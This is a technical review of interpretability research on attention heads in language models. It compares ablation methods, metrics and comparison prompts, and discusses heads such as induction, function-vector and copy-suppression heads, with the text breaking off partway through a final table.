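Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that different heads matter for two measurements that researchers have called "in-context learning". Few-shot accuracy is the share of new cases a model gets right after seeing a few examples. The token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token of an ordinary text minus the loss at the 500th. It is larger when the model makes better use of a long context.

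The researchers compared two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, the researchers shuffled the labels in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average from correctly labelled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

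The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads had no members in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran ablations in which they removed the top heads of one kind but spared any that were in the top 2% of the other.

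Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it a lot. When they measured the token-loss difference instead, averaged over 10,000 texts, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. An influential 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference to credit in-context learning to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the apparent conflict with their own result to that choice of metric.

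Function-vector heads are selected using few-shot prompts, while induction scores are computed on random repeated tokens, so the selection method somewhat favours function-vector heads on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by testing on tasks that were not used for selection. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) also found that function-vector heads are causally important for in-context tasks that require more than copying.

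These are different quantities, and the subtraction in the token-loss difference can change which heads seem more important. Suppose that removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.30 at token 50 and by 0.32 at token 500, while removing another group raises it by 0.05 and 0.20. Removing the first group raises the loss more at both positions but reduces the token-loss difference by only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the second.

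In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads from an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and two variants, one that gained layers during training and one that reuses a block of layers. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. The researchers also measured the loss at each position after removing 9% of the heads. The damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, so much of it cancels when one position's loss is subtracted from another's to get the token-loss difference. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the ordinary model, however, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more even late in the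 text, so plain loss and the token-loss difference rank the two groups in opposite orders.

Yang and colleagues found that removing induction heads caused large losses of accuracy, much as removing task-recognition heads did, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. But the two studies were partly ablating different heads under the same name. Yang and colleagues did not exclude heads that did both jobs, and they defined induction heads by the attention paid from the end of the prompt to the example labels, which selects for heads that are useful in few-shot tasks.

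### Examples that contradict each other

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied prompts in which one example breaks the rule the others follow. For instance, three examples might use "?" for addition ("8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8" and "9 ? 4 = 13") while a fourth uses it for subtraction ("7 ? 2 = 5"). Across four models and two tasks, a single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58.

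The researchers scored heads in two ways. The vulnerability score multiplies a head's attention to an example by the relative change in the head's output when that example is wrong. The susceptibility score uses logit attribution, which calculates a head's direct contribution to the logits, to measure how much the head's preference for the correct rule over the wrong one drops when the example is wrong. High vulnerability scores occur mostly in early and middle layers, and high susceptibility scores in late ones.

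Removing a few vulnerable or susceptible heads made the models more accurate on prompts with a bad example, while removing random heads made them less accurate. The largest relative gains were 11.12% from removing vulnerable heads, in Llama-3.2-3B, and 10.33% from removing susceptible heads, in Qwen3-0.6B. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model above 7 billion parameters, gained at most 4.63% from removing vulnerable heads and 2.00% (±1.41) from removing susceptible heads. The evidence that susceptible heads matter is therefore weak at that size.

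For the late heads, Jiao and colleagues used logit attribution, which scores each head on what it writes in response to the input it actually receives. They decided against activation patching, although they had matching prompts with and without the error, because replacing an early head's output with its value from the clean prompt can remove the conflict before the late layers have to resolve it. The model then answers correctly, and the early head gets a high score although it does nothing to settle conflicts. They count such heads as false positives.

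Patching measures a head's total effect, while logit attribution measures only its direct effect. An early head that introduces the conflict is a false positive in a search for heads that resolve it, but a correct result in a search for the causes of the wrong answer. Logit attribution is also biased toward late layers, because early heads act largely through the layers above them. The concentration of susceptible heads near the output is therefore weaker evidence for a separate late stage of conflict resolution than it appears.

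## How the replacement activation and the comparison prompt change the result

The choice of replacement can change a head's rank as much as the choice of metric. To see why, split the head's output on an input x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

A head's output on an input x can be split into μ, its average output over a reference set of inputs, and δ(x), whatever is particular to x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why ablations disagree. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes δ(x) and keeps μ. Resample ablation keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with δ(x′), which carries information about another input x′.

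Mean and resample ablation depend on both the prompts under test and the prompts that supply the replacement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both methods delete only what varies across the replacement prompts. Suppose a head raises the logit of every name by the same amount whenever the next token should be a name. Its output is the same on all IOI sentences, so mean ablation over those sentences gives it a score of zero on any metric, while zero ablation can give it a large score on probability or loss.

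If the model responds roughly linearly to the change, mean and resample ablation lower the logit difference by the same amount on average, because δ(x′) averages to zero. Resample ablation should then give about twice the KL score, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change and, for independent inputs, the average squared size of δ(x) − δ(x′) is twice that of δ(x).

### What the comparison prompt holds fixed

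A matched comparison prompt narrows the test further, because whatever the two prompts share cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations carry several facts, including the language of the sentence and the landmark it mentions. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that handle the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds those that handle the landmark and recall its location. They suggest using a pair of Colosseum prompts, one ending in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", to find the components that determine which attribute the model recalls.

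A head that tracks only the language, or only that the answer should be a place, would get no score from the Louvre prompt, even if the model depends heavily on it.

IOI offers more choices, because the prompt has three name slots. The original here is "John and Mary … John", with the answer "Mary":

| Comparison prompt | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now the first name, "John" | The answer's identity and its position |
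| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is "John", still in second place | The answer's identity but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, but not the pattern | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | The detection of a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names and the repetition | All the components relevant to the task |

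Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring, since these help identify what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

In Zhang and Nanda's two IOI experiments, the heads they detected depended on which names they corrupted. When they corrupted the second "John", by changing the name or adding noise, they missed L9H6 and L10H0 on every metric. When they corrupted the first two names instead, they detected all three name movers in five of the six combinations of metric and corruption method, but no S-inhibition heads.

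The difference probably comes from which names remain in the comparison prompt. "John and Mary … Mary" contains both names, and the model just outputs the other one. Restoring one S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, so it can have a larger effect than restoring a single name mover. This prompt is therefore suited to finding how the model selects a name. When random names fill the first two slots, "Mary" is absent from the prompt, so redirecting attention can't recover it. Only a head whose copied output already contains "Mary" can do that, which makes this prompt suited to finding the heads that deliver the name.

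### Gaussian noise

Instead of writing a second prompt, researchers sometimes corrupt the original by adding random noise to the embedding of a key token, which is the vector the model starts from. They then restore the original activations one at a time. Zhang and Nanda used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

Wang and colleagues had found that L0H10 helps with IOI by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling the repetition. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the head wrongly appeared harmful on both probability and KL divergence. It reads the noisy embedding almost directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

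The noise also disturbed heads much later in the model. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the second "John" was changed to "Mary", they put a similar share on "John" instead. Under noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring all the S-inhibition heads recovered 0.49 of the logit difference under noise and 1.04 after the name swap, where 1 is full recovery. A head can therefore get a low score under noise because the heads that read its output no longer work properly.

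Zhang and Nanda's results on the greater-than task only partly support their claim that noise and replacement find mostly disjoint sets of heads. Measured by logit difference, three of the five helpful heads are the same (L7H10, L9H1 and L10H4), although noise also finds three negative heads that replacement doesn't. Measured by probability, the two methods share two heads, and noise finds five others.

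One advantage of noise on IOI is that both negative heads show up when probability is the metric. Noise left "Mary" with an average probability of 0.13, compared with 0.03 after the name swap, so the probability had enough room to fall. Zhang and Nanda still prefer replacing tokens where possible, because the model then runs on ordinary text. They use noise only when no suitable replacement exists or the tokens don't line up.

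### One circuit with many scores

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They used mean ablation, replaced whole head outputs, and treated a head as part of the circuit only at specified token positions. Miller and colleagues varied these choices on the same circuit.

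Miller and colleagues found that resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole outputs. Ablating individual connections, or edges, rather than whole outputs raised the score substantially. An edge is the route by which one component reads another's output, so cutting it doesn't affect other components that read the same output. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated edges and specified the positions, which best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. Ignoring positions when choosing what to ablate lowered the score, even though keeping the circuit's components intact at every position is a looser test.

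The score also depended on how many sentences were averaged. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as they used more. An average over a few sentences probably still contains information about the particular names in them, which averaging over more sentences removes.

Mean and resample ablation give clearly different results when Pythia-2.8B has to name the sport of a football, baseball or basketball player. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it got about a third of the answers right, about what guessing would get. It got none right under resample ablation, because the replacement activations always came from a player of a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer in place of the right one.

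These tests score whole circuits, so they don't directly show how the ranking of individual heads would change. But researchers use such scores to decide which components to include in a circuit, and Miller and colleagues argue that another method might have led to a different IOI circuit.

### A model with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues tested whether a single replacement activation gives the true answer and the others only approximate it. They used a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program instead of training, so that every step was known. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x".

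The model's second layer has one head, L1H0, which receives each letter's position from the input. The model needs this information, but the positions are the same for every string of a given length. Replacing the input to L1H0 with its value on another string of the same length therefore changes nothing, and resample ablation leaves that connection out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the information, so the connection has to be in the circuit.

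Earlier work treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and graded three search algorithms against it, all of which used resample ablation or an approximation to it. All three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to score connections, then graded all three against the resample-ablation circuit. Each algorithm recovered that circuit perfectly.

Even with complete knowledge of a model, we can't say which parts matter until we define the task. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should cover only which name the model outputs.

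Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also hold that the comparison prompt largely defines the task. In *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods, they found IOI circuits with a fast gradient-based method and measured each circuit's distance from the full model, where 0 is best. In GPT-2 small, the distance was 0.03 for circuits found with comparison prompts and 0.29 for circuits found with mean ablation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distances were 0.01 and 0.04. They expected this gap because the test also used comparison prompts.

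### The least harmful constant

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement activation itself, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put later components into a state that never arose in training. They argue that an importance score should measure only deletion.

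Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant a* that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(model on x with the output set to a, model on x)

L measures the distance between the intact model's predictions and the ablated model's, using KL divergence on IOI. Because the target is the intact model's output, removing a negative head also counts as damage. The replacement constant has no formula, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

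No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss than the constant a*. The average loss from a random replacement, such as a resampled activation, is an average over many constants, and none of them gives a lower loss than a*. Since a* also carries no information about the input, any excess over the optimal score must be spoofing.

For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on IOI, the optimal score was 11.1% of the zero-ablation score, 17.7% of the resample score and 33.0% of the mean score. By this measure, at least two-thirds of a typical mean-ablation score comes from the replacement. These percentages put resample scores at about 1.9 times mean scores, close to the factor of two expected for KL from the split into μ and δ(x).

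The ablation methods also produced different rankings, so their scores did not differ only by a constant factor. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from matched comparison prompts. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resample and 0.907 for optimal ablation. The highest correlation favours optimal ablation only if matched prompts are a good standard, and Li and Janson think matched prompts can also add some spoofing.

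Optimal ablation can miss a head whose contribution is essential but constant, because the fitted constant can reproduce that contribution and give the head a score of zero. The fitting also takes a lot of compute. Mueller and colleagues found full optimal ablation impractical as models grew, and they found that a version using less compute did about as well as mean ablation.

### Zero against mean in newer models

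A small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows how much the measured importance of a single head can differ between zero and mean ablation. On layer 12, the experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the residual stream into thousands of separate features. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated token. The experimenter then ablated heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences that contain a token pair A B and later repeat A.

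| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| L12H3 | −57% | +7% |
| L12H0 | −19% | +4% |
| L12H6 | −12% | +1% |
| L12H2 | about 0% | +14% |

L12H3 seems to drive the feature under zero ablation, but no head does under mean ablation. The experimenter attributes the difference to zero ablation forcing the model into a state that never occurred in training, but warns that the work covers one model and one layer, takes its effect sizes from one run, and doesn't include resample ablation. The mean-ablation result is also consistent with many small contributions or a set of backup heads.

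Another possible explanation is that mean ablation leaves L12H3's signal in place. The average, μ, was taken over the same sequences, all of which contain a repeated token. If L12H3 outputs a "this token is a repeat" signal on all of them, μ includes that signal. Averaging over sequences without repeats would help to distinguish this explanation from an artefact of zero ablation.

Other comparisons show much closer agreement. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated whole circuits in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, and accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97.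 Both studies removed preselected groups of components, and many of the components in Li and Subramani's groups were MLP blocks. The results show that removing an important group can have a similar effect under both methods, but not that the methods would rank single heads alike.

Results from different replacement activations are also less likely to agree when the ablation covers most of the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested docstring circuits by replacing the activations on every connection outside the circuit with activations from comparison prompts. Switching to mean ablation reduced accuracy to zero for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

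### What each replacement can establish

The table assumes that self-repair is not hiding the effect, which can make a small score misleading under any of these methods.

| Replacement | What a large effect supports | What a small effect leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The model needs something in the head's output, or the zero itself disrupts later components | Little, for the inputs tested |
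| Mean | The model uses information that varies across the reference set | The head's constant contribution may be essential |
| Resample, unrelated input | The model uses varying information, or the other input's information misleads it | The head's constant contribution may be essential |
| Matched comparison prompt | The head carries information about the difference between the prompts | The head may matter for anything the prompts share |
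| Gaussian noise, then restoring the head | The head's output changes the result of a damaged run | Later heads may be too disturbed to use the output |
| Optimal constant | No fixed output can stand in for the head | A fixed output from the head may still be essential |

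## Heads whose effect comes from a small share of inputs

Most studies average a head's effect across examples, which can hide a head that matters a great deal on a few inputs.

Suppose that removing head T raises the loss by 2 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) on 1% of tokens and doesn't change it on the rest, while removing head U raises it by 0.03 nats on every token. The mean effect is 0.02 nats for T and 0.03 for U, so U ranks first. But if we average only over the 1% of tokens where each head has its largest effect, T scores 2 and U still scores 0.03. Removing T cuts the probability of the correct token to about a seventh of its original value on the tokens it affects, while removing U lowers that probability by about 3% on every token.

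T is also easy to miss. About 37% of samples of 100 independent tokens contain no tokens that depend on T (0.99^100), so T scores exactly zero. Another 37% contain one such token, which gives T a mean of 0.02. The remaining 26% contain two or more, which raises the mean to 0.04 or higher and ranks T above U. A sample needs about 300 independent tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one that depends on T. Sampling whole passages requires more tokens, because neighbouring tokens tend to be alike.

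### Describing the tail

Sort a head's per-example effects from largest to smallest. Several statistics describe the large end of the list:

- The q-quantile is the value that a fraction q of the effects do not exceed. The 0.5-quantile is the median.
- The worst-k% average is the mean of the largest k% of effects.
- The share of the total from the top k% is the sum of the largest k% of effects divided by the sum of all of them.
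- The fraction above a threshold is the proportion of inputs on which the effect exceeds a chosen value.

| Statistic | Head T | Head U |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Median | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.95-quantile | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.995-quantile | 2 | 0.03 |
| Worst-1% average | 2 | 0.03 |
| Worst-5% average | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Share of the total from the top 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Fraction above 0.01 | 1% | 100% |
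| Fraction above 0.1 | 1% | 0% |

A quantile ignores the size of the effects above it, so the 0.95-quantile misses T altogether, while the worst-5% average includes the tokens that depend on T. T scores higher than U on the worst-k% average for every k below about 67, so the exact choice of k matters little in this example. The threshold matters more, because U ranks first with a threshold of 0.01 and T ranks first with 0.1.

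The share of the total measures how concentrated a head's effect is, not how large it is. Dividing all of T's effects by a thousand would make the head negligible but leave its share at 100%. The share equals k/100 times the worst-k% average, divided by the mean, so it can exceed 100% when some effects are negative. It becomes unstable when helpful and harmful effects nearly cancel, because the mean is then close to zero.

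### Copy suppression in L10H7

L10H7 in GPT-2 small is an unusually well-documented example of a head whose benefit comes largely from a small share of tokens. McDougall and colleagues describe copy suppression, its main role, in three steps. With the text "All's fair in love and", they are:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, here a second "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the first "love".
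3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including the correct "war".

The researchers first looked for these steps in the head's weights, using simplified inputs that each represent a single token. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of" and "that". For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to it more than to any other. Results for the last step were similar on real text. When L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on an earlier token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases.

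McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and ranked the model's next-token predictions by how much the ablation raised the loss. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's reduction in loss.

They then sampled from this top 5% and found that 80% of the cases were copy suppression. A case counted only if a token from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions before L10H7 acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. In one example, "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the model leans towards repeating "Adobe", but the next word is "passwords".

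That sample covers only the completions where the head helps most, while the 76.9% from the earlier KL test covers all of the text. That test lets the head only lower the logit of the word it attends to, and only respond to the 5% of context words that the model considers most likely to come next. When the researchers sorted completions into 100 equal groups by the KL divergence that mean ablation caused, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the head's effect in the top group. Copy suppression therefore describes the head best on the tokens where the head changes the output most. The same pattern holds for the absolute change in loss, where copy suppression explained 45% of the effect overall and 73.3% in the group with the most extreme changes.

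Most of the unexplained effect lies in what the head writes rather than where it attends. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only the output preserved 81.1%. Related words probably account for some of the difference. In 42% of the cases with strong attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as the singular of a plural or the same word with a capital letter.

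L10H7 hurts performance on IOI because every prompt triggers copy suppression and the suppressed word is always the right answer. On web text, the model only sometimes strongly predicts a repeated word, and that prediction is often wrong. Testing on IOI prompts alone would make the head seem always active and always harmful.

A head that suppresses names can also help with this kind of task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) mean-ablated the heads of three Pythia models one at a time. The preference for the correct name over the repeated one dropped most when the ablated head was L8H9 in the 160-million-parameter model, L12H12 in the 410-million model and L11H0 in the 1-billion model. All three heads attend strongly to the repeated name and lower its logit, which makes the correct name more likely. L10H7 performs much the same operation but attends to the correct name, so its score is negative.

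### Confidence, loss and KL divergence

The loss function helps explain why a minority of tokens can dominate a suppression head's average effect. Suppose earlier layers give a copied word a probability of 0.9, and L10H7 reduces it to 0.7 and spreads the difference over the other words in proportion to their probabilities. If the copied word is right, the head raises the loss by ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 nats. If it is wrong, the correct word's probability triples, and the loss falls by ln 3 = 1.10 nats. The head therefore lowers the average loss if the copied word is wrong more than about 19% of the time. If it were wrong 30% of the time, the head would raise the loss on the other 70% of these tokens but still lower the average by 0.15 nats.

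McDougall and colleagues measured L10H7's effect on the model's confidence in two ways. One was entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Most heads lower entropy through their direct contribution to the logits, but L10H7 raises it and is the clearest outlier among the heads.

The other was calibration. When a calibrated model gives its prediction a probability of 0.7, it is right about 70% of the time, and an overconfident model is right less often than that. Most heads add to GPT-2 small's overconfidence, while L10H7 reduces it. The paper also states that removing L10H7's direct effect makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts its own result and is probably a slip, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident.

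It is unclear whether the head formed during training because it improves calibration. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the better calibration might be a side effect of correcting crude copying by earlier layers. Another possibility is that the head offsets GPT-2 small's tendency to predict the current token again, which arises because the model uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits. That can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

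Loss and KL divergence can give different pictures of these effects. Part of L10H7's influence passes through L11H10, the other negative head, which also suppresses copied words. Normally, L11H10 suppresses a word less if L10H7 has already lowered that word's logit. McDougall and colleagues cut L10H7's indirect paths but kept its direct contribution to the logits. L11H10 then suppressed the word as strongly as if L10H7 had not lowered its logit, so the two heads together suppressed it too much. The loss rose about twice as much as when the researchers left the connection between the two heads intact, but the KL divergence was nearly the same.

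One possible reason is that KL weights each token by its probability in the intact model. If an ablation halves the correct token's probability from 0.002 to 0.001, the loss rises by 0.69, but that token adds only 0.0014 to the KL divergence. McDougall and colleagues mention this as a general limitation of KL, which may also explain the result for L11H10. The tokens whose loss rises most are therefore not always those with the largest KL divergence, so a worst-1% average can cover different tokens under each metric.

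### Spread between prompts in the IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues found that effects vary widely even among prompts built from templates, which all call for the same skill. They scored the IOI circuit on each prompt separately, by the percentage of the logit difference that it kept under mean ablation. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, spanned up to 50 percentage points, and several prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

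Such extreme scores can arise when the intact logit difference is close to zero. Let m_i be the intact model's logit difference on prompt i and c_i the circuit's. There are two ways to average the percentage over n prompts:

ratio of means = Σ_i c_i / Σ_i m_i

mean of ratios = (1/n) Σ_i (c_i / m_i)

An invented example with three prompts shows how far apart they can be:

| Prompt | Intact model | Circuit | Ratio |
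|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 10,100% |

The ratio of means is 8.21/9.01, or 91%, while the mean of ratios is 3,420%. The ratio of means weights each prompt by m_i, so prompts on which the model has almost no preference barely affect it. The mean of ratios weights every prompt equally, and it can penalise a circuit for preferring the right name. If the intact model slightly prefers the wrong name (−0.1) and the circuit prefers the right one (+1), the prompt scores −1,000%.

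The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit is a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they took the mean of ratios. The ratio of means is more stable, but it can still differ from the result on every actual prompt. A circuit could score 87% by keeping 37% of the logit difference on half the prompts and 137% on the rest. Miller and colleagues worry that searching for circuits with a good average will select ones whose errors balance out in this way. They found a similar spread in the docstring circuit, measured by the probability of the correct answer, and they recommend checking the worst case as well as the average.

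In the same year, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three circuits. For each task they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, resample-ablated everything outside the circuit for all one million pairs, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model:

| Task | Mean | Median | 0.99-quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
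| Docstring | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

These distributions are wide, but unlike head T's, their medians are close to their means, so the typical pair has a large effect. By the formula for shares, the top 1% of IOI pairs account for only 1.8% to 2.8% of the total.

On IOI, many of the worst pairs involved a romantic object, "kiss" or "necklace", and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in such sentences. On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared a replacement prompt with an argument called "file", which the circuit then tended to predict. The extreme effects on this task therefore came mostly from the replacement prompt rather than the prompts being tested.

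Estimating high quantiles also takes a lot of data. According to the same paper, a researcher who uses the sample's 0.96-quantile as an upper bound on the true 0.95-quantile needs 1,282 independent inputs for 95% confidence. A similar bound on the 0.999-quantile, with 99.9% confidence and a tighter margin, takes 31,236.

Later work suggests that some of the spread occurs because a model can solve different prompts in different ways. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits fell into distinct clusters, which depended heavily on name order in GPT-2 small and on smaller wording changes in Pythia-160M.

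The result for GPT-2 small is consistent with tests by Miller and colleagues, in which the circuit scored higher on "John and Mary … John" than on "Mary and John … John". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also found two groups of prompts for the same task whose circuits had almost nothing in common. If a head has an effect of 1 in one such group and 0 in another of equal size, its average effect is 0.5, which doesn't match its effect in either group.

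### Self-repair on each head's top tokens

Rushing and Nanda observed that heads have a significant direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so an average of self-repair over all text would be mostly noise. They therefore averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect on the correct logit was largest. For the Pythia and smaller GPT-2 models, they started from 1 million tokens, which left about 20,000 per head. They used less text for the larger models, up to Llama-7B. On the selected tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair.

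Because the study selects each head's top 2% of tokens by direct effect, it compares heads on different inputs. It also leaves out tokens where a head works mainly through later layers. McDougall and colleagues instead selected tokens by the rise in loss after ablation. This misses tokens where self-repair fully hides a head's contribution, because the loss doesn't rise.

Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M to show how much self-repair varies between tokens. For L22H11 and L20H6, self-repair was visible on average but very noisy. For L23H1 and L20H14, the head's direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the change in the logit when they ablated the head. Measuring a head's direct effect on a particular token therefore can't replace ablating the head, even when the two measurements agree on average.

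The components that compensate for an ablated head also differ between tokens. Rushing and Nanda ablated head L10H11 in Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens where the last MLP layer compensated most. For each of these tokens, they listed the ten neurons (individual units of the MLP) that contributed most to the compensation. No neuron was listed for more than 16% of the tokens.

They also tried to express self-repair as a fraction of the head's direct effect. The direct effect is close to zero on most tokens, so the average fraction over all text took extreme, meaningless values. They therefore restricted the calculation to each head's top 2% of tokens and clipped every fraction to between 0 and 100%. Using this procedure, they estimated that the final rescaling step restores about 30% of a head's direct effect.

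Clipping makes that estimate harder to interpret. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling restores 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it restores all of the effect, or more, on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Rushing and Nanda point out that their figure partly reflects the second case, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

### Evidence from newer and larger models

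Few studies from 2025 or 2026 report how the effect of ablating a single head varies between tokens in models above a few billion parameters. Most newer work averages the effects or measures something related. Kapl and colleagues, for example, ablated heads and measured the loss on every token of 10,000 web documents, but reported averages by position in the text. If the tokens that depend on head T were spread evenly through the documents, a curve of such averages would be flat at 0.02.

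Averages by token type come closer to showing where an effect is concentrated. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) removed the part of a head cluster's output that encodes position. The loss rose by 0.0117 nats on average. It rose by 0.028 for tokens inside numbers, 0.016 for tokens that begin a word and 0.002 for punctuation, but fell by 0.006 for later pieces of words. The effect on numbers is more than twice the average, which is a mild concentration compared with head T's. A few tokens within each category could still have larger effects than these averages show.

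Studies that switch off different heads on different inputs provide indirect evidence. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. For each input, they scored every head and zeroed those that looked inactive. The most reliable sign of inactivity was usually a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. This is consistent with many heads being needed only on some inputs. But accuracy can stay the same while the model's output probabilities change, and some of the zeroed heads may be unnecessary on every input.

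In *Polar Sparsity*, Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 66 billion parameters. They kept only the heads with the largest outputs in each layer and set the others to zero. With 30% of heads active, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose by 5% in OPT-66B and by 37.4% in the smaller OPT-6.7B. The loss rose by about 0.05 and 0.32 nats, respectively.

The larger model evidently needs a smaller share of its heads on any one input, but this doesn't establish that individual heads have heavy-tailed effects. If the same heads had the largest outputs on every input, the experiment would only show that the other heads are dispensable. Output size is also an imperfect proxy for the effect of ablating a head, because later layers may barely use a large output, and a small one can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model predicts.

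## Signed and absolute averages, and heads that hurt performance

A head can help on some inputs and hurt on others, and whether those effects cancel depends on the average. If e_i is the per-example effect on input i, positive when the head was helping, the usual summaries over n inputs are:

- signed average = (1/n) Σ_i e_i
- absolute average = (1/n) Σ_i |e_i|
- squared average = (1/n) Σ_i e_i²
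- positive-only average = (1/n) Σ_i max(e_i, 0)

Four invented heads show how much the choice matters:

| Head | Effect | Signed | Absolute | Squared | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | +0.5 on half the inputs, −0.5 on the other half | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| W | +0.1 on every input | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
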